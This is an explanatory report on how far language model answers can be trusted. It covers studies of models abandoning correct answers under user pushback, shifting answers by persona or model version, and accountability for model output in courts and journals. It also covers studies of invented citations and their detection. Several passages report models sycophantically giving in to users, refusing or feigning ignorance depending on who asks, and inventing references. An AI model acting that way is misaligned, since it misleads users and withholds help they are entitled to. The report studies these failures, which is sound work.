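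Earlier parts of a conversation can change a model's later answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for a position, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9 per cent. After researching political topics on the web, GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers to political survey questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet 10.6 per cent. The two tasks involved different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

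A person may also change her view after arguing about a moral dilemma for ten rounds, and nobody would call her unreliable for it. The worry is that a user will read the model's final answer as its settled view, when it partly reflects the preceding conversation. Geng and colleagues did not test plain medical facts, on which models may change their answers much less.

Changing an answer after an objection can be right, as when a doctor rechecks a dose that a patient has questioned and finds a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, designed their experiment to separate correcting an error from giving in to the user. They tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, added a one-line objection from a user, and asked for the answer again. They then repeated the exchange without the objection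 to see how often the model changed its answer anyway.

Models differed in which objections changed their verdicts on 240 moral questions, a difference that a single score for how easily a model gives in would hide. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently than when the user didn't object, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild dispute. Neither objection had much effect on Opus 5.

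Six of the models also worked on arithmetic problems, where each answer was right or wrong. When users objected politely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. Under most of these objections, between 70 and 91 per cent of its replies included written working, up from 15 per cent, and roughly nine in ten of the reworked replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without visible working, and when the user stated an opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A user who challenged both models might see both change their answers, but should believe only Sonnet's new answer.

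Objections that come with an argument are a harder test. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed a model short arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. With their reasoning modes switched off, the seven models gave up between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4 per cent. The rates rose by an average of 7 percentage points when the researchers told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

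Objecting to a weak model's answers can do far more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one after 42 and 43 per cent of objections. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time. At the lower rate in each pair, a model that began with 80 right answers out of 100 would have about 49 after a user objected to all 100.

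Errors of this kind are also more dangerous than the erratic model's, because they follow the user's own opinion rather than occurring at random. If the woman believes that potassium is safe for everyone and says so each time she asks, she may get the same wrong answer in all five conversations, and she will take the repetition for confirmation.

Many users begin by giving the chatbot an expert role, such as leading cardiologist. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested this on six models. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the expert role lowered accuracy in all four groups of subjects. On a test of longer answers, scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics, possibly because the instruction pushes a model towards following directions at the expense of recalling facts. Telling a model to act as a safety monitor did make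 it refuse more harmful requests. But telling a model that it is a cardiologist gives it no new medical knowledge, and may make it slightly worse at using the knowledge it has.

A model's answer can also depend on who is asking. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined 2,000 cases in which a description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the description. In another 229, it withheld the answer because of what it inferred about the user's intentions. It was likely to refuse a user who claimed to be a skilled safecracker, even on unrelated questions. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) found that most models' answers varied more between users with different backgrounds than between repeated answers to the same user, though mainly in emphasis. Good advisers also adapt their explanations to the listener, as a doctor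 does when explaining blood pressure to a nurse or a child, but they don't claim ignorance of something they know because of who is asking.

Updating a model can also change its answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how models marked essays before and after five updates, and every update changed how severely the model marked. A standard measure of agreement between markers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and then fell from 4.5 to 4.6, so there was no steady trend that a teacher could have allowed for.

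A new version of a model can also score better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On one set of programming problems, each old version solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed between 10 and 17 of those. In another example, the older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

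Some of the difference between two tests of a model is variation that occurs even when nobody has updated it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which a single version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026) could not reproduce several of its own results on frontier models six weeks later, with the same prompts and testing program. The cause might have been a new version of the model or a change in its settings.

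It would be odd to call an updated model inconsistent for correcting an error. Medical textbooks also change between editions, and patients benefit. But a textbook's edition number is on its cover, while a chatbot often keeps the same name when the model behind it changes.

### Whether inconsistency disqualifies a model

A jury may stop believing a witness who contradicts herself under cross-examination. Language models often contradict themselves, so someone might conclude that nothing they say should count as evidence.

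Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* criticises an inconsistency in how people treat chatbots, not in the chatbots' own views. He argues that people weigh a chatbot's claims about history or law but dismiss in advance its claims about its own inner states, such as the claim that it finds a problem interesting. They often justify this by saying that the chatbot merely learned such phrases from human writing. But it also learned the date of the Battle of Hastings from human writing, so if that were a good enough reason, it would rule out both kinds of claim.

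He accepts that people may trust a source less in a field where its record is poor, as they might trust a mathematician less about cooking, but he objects to dismissing a whole category of statements without looking at any of them. Even for reports about inner states, he treats inconsistency as a matter of degree. He would have less confidence in a model's reports if they varied arbitrarily with small changes to the prompt, and more if they stayed the same across many contexts in a way that training couldn't explain.

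The same approach works for factual answers. A rule that excluded any source that contradicts itself would reject the erratic model, whose majority answer is right 94 per cent of the time, and keep the steady one, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A better rule would lower trust where the contradictions occur. If a chatbot says yes as often as no when asked the same question repeatedly, the woman learns nothing from it about that question and should look elsewhere. But if it gives three different birthdays for a minor singer, that gives her little reason to doubt what it tells her about salt.

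Inconsistency should probably count more against a model in Petruzella's field than in hers. Nobody can compare a model's report of an inner state directly with the state, so agreement among the reports is one of the few things an investigator can check. Researchers have run trials on salt and blood pressure, so a model that wavered about salt could still lead her to a good one. Consistent answers about salt could also be wrong.

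Another version of the argument from the witness doesn't depend on accuracy. A contradiction embarrasses a witness partly because she stands by her statement. If a chatbot would have told the woman the opposite had she worded her question differently or voiced a different opinion, it is hard to see in what sense it stands by its answer. Taking a majority of its answers improves her chance of being right, but it doesn't give her anyone who stands by the result.

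## Does a source need to be answerable for what it says?

If a doctor gives the woman with raised blood pressure bad advice about potassium, she can go back and ask why. She can also complain to the hospital, and if the harm is serious she can sue. The doctor is accountable, which here means open to challenge, correction and sanction. The woman can challenge a chatbot too, and it will often apologise, but being wrong costs it nothing. (Apologies of this kind are the subject of Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*. An apology normally accepts responsibility for a mistake, and it isn't clear that a chatbot has any responsibility to accept.)

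Mizrahi and Sparrow et al. both think that a model is less credible if no human is accountable for its output. That view is easiest to defend if accountability makes answers more likely to be true, as well as giving people someone to blame.

### How accountability can improve answers

Suppose a doctor is 90 per cent sure of a dose and could look it up in five minutes. If she is wrong, there is a one in five chance that somebody will trace the mistake to her, and she would then spend about fifty hours on letters and meetings. If she doesn't check, she loses an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 hours, or one hour, so she should look it up even if she cares nothing for the patient. If nobody could trace the mistake, only her conscience would give her a reason to check.

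A citation strengthens that reason. A claim that "studies show" something is hard to check, but anyone can look up an exact reference. If giving one raises the doctor's chance of getting caught to four in five, she loses four hours on average by not checking. Her patient can therefore take the reference as a sign that she probably checked, even without reading it. A chatbot faces no such loss, so its references don't support the same inference. Invented references may be so convincing partly because readers are used to getting references from people, who have good reason not to make them up.

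Accountability also helps people trace errors. A hospital that discovers one wrong dose can find out who recommended it, ask why, and look through that doctor's other prescriptions. In principle, a chatbot company could do this better than a hospital, because it may be able to search millions of conversations for the same mistake. But someone has to report the mistake first, and the company needs a reason to search for other cases.

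*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, connects answerability with what it means to assert something. A person who makes a claim implies that she will keep considering new evidence and resolving contradictions if others want to pursue the matter with her. A patient can return to her doctor in a month with a newspaper article that contradicts the doctor's advice. If a chatbot gave her the advice and she returns to it with the article, she may be dealing with a different model that has no record of the first conversation.

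### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

The most developed argument that language models cannot assert anything because nobody can sanction them comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*. They set two requirements for being able to assert:

1. The entity must produce outputs with descriptive functions.
2. The agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function, roughly, if its job is to represent how things are. A fuel gauge's needle has that job, so it is wrong if it points to "full" when the tank is empty. A blob in a lava lamp may look like Italy, but it isn't wrong if the shape is inaccurate, because representing Italy isn't its job. The fuel gauge still cannot assert anything, because a driver can't hold it to account, even though the driver can replace it.

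Butlin and Viebahn argue that assertion requires sanctions because it is a social practice governed by norms. If a colleague keeps saying false things, people criticise him, stop believing him and eventually stop asking him. Bender (2024) makes a similar point about commitments that put a speaker on record. If a commitment turns out to be false, a human speaker was either lying or misinformed, but with a machine it is unclear who or what is accountable.

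Butlin and Viebahn say that if a model has only had pre-training, in which it learns to continue text, its outputs have no descriptive function. For example, if the text so far is a list of popular myths about diet, a good continuation may well be another myth. The model has then done what its training selected it to do, even though the sentence is false.

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a narrower goal. Some of this training rewards "groundedness", or agreement with a source, and some rewards "correctness". A false sentence from a model trained this way is something like a wrong reading on a gauge. Butlin and Viebahn accept that these models may produce outputs with descriptive functions, but argue that the models cannot assert anything because users cannot sanction them.

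One could object that training is itself a kind of sanction. When raters mark an answer down, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers less likely. The low mark is, in a thin sense, a bad consequence, and it leads to a change in the model's behaviour.

But the requirement is about sanction by those the entity interacts with, and the woman asking about salt isn't one of the raters. She can click a thumbs-down button, and the company might use her click to train a later model. This is somewhat like a patient complaining to a medical board whose members she will never meet. But the doctor knows about the board before she gives her advice, so she can check a dose today because of what might happen next year. Training can change a model without the model foreseeing anything, and a lower score probably doesn't matter to it in the way that losing a licence matters to a doctor.

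So training probably isn't a sanction in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, but it can have some of the same effects. A developer who rewards right answers may end up with a model that searches or recalculates before answering, which is what the threat of a complaint was supposed to make the doctor do. This only works where the raters can recognise a mistake. If they can't tell an invented trial from a real one, they will reward convincing inventions, and training will make the problem worse. For someone who wants to know whether to eat less salt, how well training corrects mistakes matters more than whether it counts as a sanction.

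### Reliable but unaccountable

A natural reply is that a source can be reliable without being accountable. Suppose a note in a guest house bathroom says that the hot tap is on the right. Nobody knows who wrote it, and nobody could punish the writer, but hundreds of guests have found that it is true. A new guest who has heard this from the others can reasonably believe the note. If accountability is valuable because it makes sources reliable, it seems unnecessary for a source that is already reliable.

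Accountability can make answers worse. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order unnecessary tests or decline to give an opinion. It also matters whom a speaker answers to. An analyst whose employer is selling the shares he recommends is accountable to that employer rather than to the people who read his recommendations.

The reply shows that a hearer can have a well-founded belief without anyone to hold to account. But the guests' evidence is about the past. If a plumber swaps the taps, the note becomes false, and it is nobody's job to correct it. This hardly matters in a guest house, where taps rarely move. It matters much more with a chatbot, because the woman may learn little about the version she is using now from excellent results on last spring's version. If a hospital will have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes, it has a reason to test each new version before she uses it.

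Accountability is therefore most useful where a track record goes out of date quickly. Without accountability, the woman needs other evidence that the chatbot is still as good as it was. She may not have to complain herself. Drivers benefit from a speed limit that only the police can enforce, and a patient might likewise benefit from what hospitals and law firms demand of the same model, since they can take their money elsewhere.

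### Who could answer for a model

If a model cannot be accountable, perhaps a person or company can be accountable on its behalf. When a press secretary reads out a minister's statement, the assertion is the minister's. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn discuss AI systems that generate such assertions for human agents.

According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers on the subject, including Butlin and Viebahn, fill the responsibility gap by making a chatbot's owners responsible. The paper objects that the commitments people make in speech are to particular people. If a woman's friend promises to help her move house, she is entitled to that friend's help, and a stranger who offers to take the blame doesn't become the one who promised. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), by Williams and Bayne, also finds proxy assertion an unsatisfactory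 account of what chatbots do.

The minister approved the press secretary's statement, but nobody at the chatbot company has seen the chatbot's sentence about beetroot juice. The company might still be answerable for it, since shops are bound by things their assistants say without the owner's knowledge. But a shop assistant usually understands roughly what she has authority to say, and her employer relies on that.

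This question has already come up in law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

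Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The chatbot's answer also linked to the page that stated the real policy, so it came with what this report calls an unsupported citation. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. That reasoning was sensible for a small claim against an airline about its own fares. However, the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it's much less clear that it would help someone who got a wrong answer about potassium from a general-purpose chatbot.

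A Georgia court, by contrast, ruled for the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued for defamation. He lost partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could be wrong and the journalist had quickly found out that it was. The cases don't conflict, because defamation and misleading a customer are different legal wrongs, but they suggest that a company's responsibility depends heavily on what it invites people to rely on. Air Canada offered its chatbot as a source of information about the airline, whereas a developer that tells everyone to check important answers is passing much of the responsibility to the user.

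### The person who signs

Professionals who use a model's output usually have to answer for it themselves. The leading American example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case Magnus cites in which ChatGPT invented court opinions. One of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed the court filing without reading any of the cases in it.

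Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm, and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He accepted that lawyers could use AI for help, but said that they have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate, and that these two had stood by the opinions after the court questioned whether they existed.

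Even experts in the relevant field can miss a language model's errors and be held responsible for them. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, the state relied on a sworn declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock said he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had missed the errors, but he stood by the declaration's substance. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it. She accepted that he was an expert on the dangers of AI, but said the false references had destroyed his credibility with her.

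Hancock may well have been right about deepfakes. He was still an expert by Goldman's definition, since a few bad references don't remove a career's worth of true beliefs. But a court has to decide whether to rely on a particular document, and a judge who finds three bad references in it has little reason to assume that its author checked the rest. Expert witnesses can also get into trouble over AI in front of a jury. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

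Judges make the same mistakes. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, including made-up quotations, and a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes how the New Jersey judge, Julien Neals, blamed an intern's use of AI when the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned him. Neals then banned his chambers staff from using AI for research and drafting.

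It is hard to tell how well the threat of sanctions works. *Mata* was front-page news, yet three years later Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes mounting sanctions against lawyers for irresponsible use of AI. Penalties may not deter people, or far more lawyers may now use AI and most of them check its output. At least one court is content with penalties. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no special orders about AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

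In *Mata*, the Minnesota case and the withdrawn rulings, the errors came to light because an opponent had a reason to look up the references and the training to do it. The woman with raised blood pressure has no opponent to check what she is told. If her doctor signs off on a chatbot's mistaken claim about beetroot juice, she has someone to complain to, but she may never find out that the claim was wrong.

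### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American rule-makers have been working out what a federal court should do when someone offers a machine's conclusion as evidence without an expert to answer for it.

The starting point is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers human experts. An expert must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling her must also show that four things are more likely than not:

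- (a) her specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) her opinion reliably applies those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

If an expert uses AI to reach her opinion, Rule 702 already applies. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that there is a gap when a party offers the AI's output directly, or through a witness who only "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

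The rule against hearsay doesn't fill this gap. It generally keeps out statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the person who made them, but nobody can cross-examine a program in any setting. A federal appeals court had already faced a simpler version of the problem in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), which involved a marker that Google Earth had automatically placed on a satellite image and labelled with coordinates. The judges were willing to say that the program had made an assertion, but the hearsay rule covers only assertions by people, so it did not keep the marker out, though the marker's reliability was a separate question.

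The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025 applied tests (a) to (d) to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. Law360's *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025) gives the example of a digital analysis of whether two works in a copyright dispute are substantially similar. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", so a party could still use a thermometer reading without meeting those tests.

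A hypothetical case shows how the tests would work. The woman sues a company that sold her beetroot juice as a treatment, and the company offers her chatbot's answer as evidence that the juice lowers blood pressure by eight points. The answer might help a jury if it were sound, but it rests on a single tiny study, which is hardly sufficient data. If the chatbot had made up the study, there would be no data at all. The company would also have to show that the chatbot's method of answering medical questions is reliable, and that the chatbot applied it properly to her, taking into account any drugs she takes. She would probably keep the answer out of court.

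### Is machine output testimony?

The proposal had two public hearings and drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many commenters objected to its scope. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, the American Association for Justice warned that "machine-generated" would cover surveillance footage and location data. The American Bar Association thought the rule redundant, but the New York City Bar Association saw a gap, because existing checks on whether evidence is genuine don't detect hidden errors in an algorithm.

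A more philosophical complaint was that Rule 702 is about people. One commenter in the hearing materials in Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges should not have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to models and algorithms, and wanted the committee to write separate standards for "machine opinions".

This is a good objection to test (c) in particular. A toxicologist can describe her method for measuring a drug in blood, and other toxicologists can say whether it is sound. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same method, so a judge learns very little from being told that the method is reliable or unreliable in general. The judge needs to know how often it gives the right answer to questions like the one in the case.

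Rule 707 only requires a judge to consider what would happen if a witness had given the same opinion, so its supporters don't have to claim that machine output is testimony. In *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers explains that it endorsed the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony. That seems the right comparison for a court to make, since a juror who hears that a program found a match may give it as much weight as an expert's opinion, whether or not it counts as testimony.

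Critics also feared that a rule for evidence offered without experts would encourage people not to use experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", so the rule would not cover ordinary video footage.

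### The revised text and its fate

The committee's redraft, which Furman's report sets out, covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. It puts the four tests in Rule 707 itself and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The most important change is that a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to vouch for the output by explaining how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a court could accept other proof.

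According to a draft note, that proof might include convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The note tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether others can reproduce the output. Ideally, independent evaluators and the opposing party should have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, though it could still admit it if an expert explains the training and shows that errors are rare.

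A commercial chatbot would have trouble meeting these conditions because the version that gave the answer may no longer be available, and a reworded question may produce a different answer. The note suggests that an opponent could discredit AI output by showing its earlier inconsistencies, as lawyers do with human witnesses. But it says the lack of cross-examination is still a concern, and recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

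The draft's position is somewhere between those of Sparrow et al. and Iizuka. It normally requires a person who can answer questions, but it makes an exception for a system whose record is so good that no such person is needed. The expert's task is also narrower than a doctor's. She has to defend only the system's reliability, and she might do that well without having an opinion about beetroot juice.

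On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised rule for another round of comment and planned to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. The Standing Committee, to which the committee reports, met on June 3 and 4 and sent the rule back for revision, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

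The advisory committee met again in Boston on October 15, opening with a panel on deepfakes that *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. The panel concerned a different draft rule, about whether a recording is genuine. The revised text of Rule 707 would need another round of public comment before it could become law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Ontario is moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting such rules, with the text due in November 2026.

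### Why a model cannot be an author

A few scientific papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release, and in January 2023 the journals *Nature* and *Science* both ruled this out. *Nature*'s reason was that authors are accountable for their work, and a language model cannot take on that accountability.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted the same position that year. Its four existing conditions for authorship require an author to contribute substantially to the work, help to write or critically revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it, which includes making sure that someone investigates any questions about its accuracy. A model could plausibly do much of the research and writing, but it cannot agree to be accountable for the work, for example by answering a reader's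 letter two years later.

Requiring authors to be accountable could leave a paper without an author if a model does nearly all the work. Suppose the model finds a proof, writes the paper and checks the proof in Lean. The model can't be an author because it isn't accountable, and a mathematician who merely signs the paper may not have contributed enough to be one either. In practice, she could probably qualify by choosing the problem, checking that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and revising the text. The requirement gives readers a person to contact about the paper, though it doesn't make the theorem any more certain.

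The medical editors also recommend that researchers not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Instead of citing the chatbot, a doctor writing about beetroot juice for one of these journals would therefore have to cite the study of eleven volunteers, whose authors can at least answer for it.

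## Do the cited sources exist, and do they support the claims?

A reader can question the researchers behind a study only if the study exists. The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether its source exists, and researchers have now checked this for several hundred thousand references that language models wrote. Checking whether a real source supports the claim is harder, and models with web search are much worse at citing sources that support their claims than at citing sources that exist.

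### References written from memory

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked the models behind ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. Fifty-five per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's did not exist, as Naser recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

Naser then collected 69,557 references from ten later models, none of which could search the web, and looked for each one in three databases of academic papers. GPT-5 mini invented the fewest, at 11.4 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most, at 56.8 per cent, which was worse than the 48.8 per cent of the older Haiku 3.5. (The true rates are probably a little lower. When a model with web access searched for 75 of the missing references, it found that 8 were real.)

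All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. This fits the fact that models recall famous papers better than obscure ones. That probably also explains why 95.6 per cent of the references given by at least three of the models were real.

Most of Naser's models were small or cheap. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching. In 55.4 per cent of responses, the title the model gave matched nothing in four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 per cent.

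Only about half of the references that led to a real paper had a correct author list. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it got every detail right in only 54.6 per cent of its responses.

The test was hard because the prompt required a complete reference, and 50 of the 69 passages had originally been published with an invented one. Perhaps no real paper fitted some of those passages, and then the only good response was to decline. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1 per cent of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable details. It invented a reference in 10.2 per cent of all its responses, or 21.3 per cent of those in which it gave an answer. The second figure helps a user judge how far to trust an answer, but the first matters too, because declining does the user no harm.

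Models invent fewer citations from memory when there are fewer sources to remember. A country has far fewer laws than there are biomedical papers, and other documents quote those laws constantly. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and counted citations of laws or sections that do not exist. The best models almost never produced one. Most of the invented citations named a nonexistent law, rather than a nonexistent section of a real law, and most of those came from two small models.

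When the researchers provided a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. The models that still invented some rarely or never used the tool. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, a 2026 study, gave models the even easier task of choosing about ten papers from a supplied list. At most 1.2 per cent of any model's citations were missing from the list.

### References found by searching

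The open web is messier than a statute book or a prepared list. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 research questions. A program requested every web address in the answers and counted an address as dead if the server returned an error or did not respond. It excluded pages that merely refused automated visitors, since nearly all of those exist. It classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine had no record of it. (The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.)

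The share of invented web addresses ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. Between 5.4 and 18.5 per cent of addresses were dead, counting both invented addresses and those of pages that had since disappeared.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their addresses, against 4.8 per cent for the eight models with ordinary search. The difference is mostly due to Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search, so the difference does not show that deep research itself makes invention more likely.

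Web pages often disappear, so a system that copies addresses from search results should sometimes cite a page that used to exist. But the archive had no record of any dead address given by four of the OpenAI models. This suggests that they were generating addresses rather than copying them, though the study had only 300 to 400 addresses from each model.

A second, larger test used questions from experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave dead links 17.4 per cent of the time in healthcare and medicine, compared with 4.0 per cent in mathematics. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower rates in medicine, at 7.1 and 5.3 per cent.

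These errors are fairly easy to remove. The researchers wrote a short program that tests whether an address works, and let the same three models use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude, and from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocks. In a check of 600 of those in a real browser, about nine in ten were live or merely blocked. The method does need a competent model, though. GPT-5 nano ran the program and then kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

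All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier. A newer chatbot might invent far fewer addresses, especially if its developer has built in a check of this kind. The study doesn't show whether any developer has done so.

### Invented references in published papers

Which references reach print also depends on whether the people who use these models check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before review, and from a library of published biomedical articles.

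Any such search misses some real works, because a database lacks them or a program misreads the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of titles that went unmatched before chatbots came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later rise above that level. This method estimates how many references were fake without identifying which ones. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 per cent of references in the published biomedical papers, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a preprint server for social science and law. If the trend held until December, the four collections would have added 146,932 invented references in 2025.

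This total is an estimate, and something other than chatbots could have contributed to the rise. But papers with more of the stylistic marks of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which makes chatbots the most likely cause. Most of the affected papers contained only a few such references among many real ones. In a set of biology preprints, about 85 per cent of the invented references remained when a journal published the paper. These findings don't show which models the authors used or how many invented references they caught and deleted.

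An audit in *The Lancet* found a far lower rate of fake references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, it verified 97.1 million references from January 2023 to February 2026 and judged 4,046 of them likely to be fake. That is about one in 24,000, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rate for biomedical papers is about one in 370. Some of the gap arises because the audit includes 2023, when invented references were still rare. The audit's definition of a fake reference probably explains more. Topaz and colleagues, who also carried out the audit, say that it flagged made-up titles attached to the identifier of an unrelated paper, so it could have missed invented references with no identifier. Still, the audit's rate rose twelvefold between 2023 and 2025, so both studies found that fake references were increasing.

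### False alarms

A detector can also flag far too many references as invented. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He withdrew the figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after a reader's question led him to check it again. His corrected rate was 0.14 per cent, or 13 invented references out of 9,012.

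The original program flagged 939 items as invented references, all of them wrongly. It had read the papers as PDFs, in which spaces between words often go missing. When a valid identifier ran into the next word, the program treated the two as one identifier, failed to find it, and flagged it as invented. Another 208 of the flagged items matched no reference at all and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 references that really were invented.

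The genuine cases were hard to spot. İlter calls most of them chimeric, because they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One took the name of a real method, REPE, and gave it a different title, three authors who had not written the paper, and an identifier in the right format for the wrong conference. Two others carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a reader who followed the link would have arrived at a real and very similar paper. (İlter judged the cases himself with help from Claude, and nobody repeated the judgements independently.)

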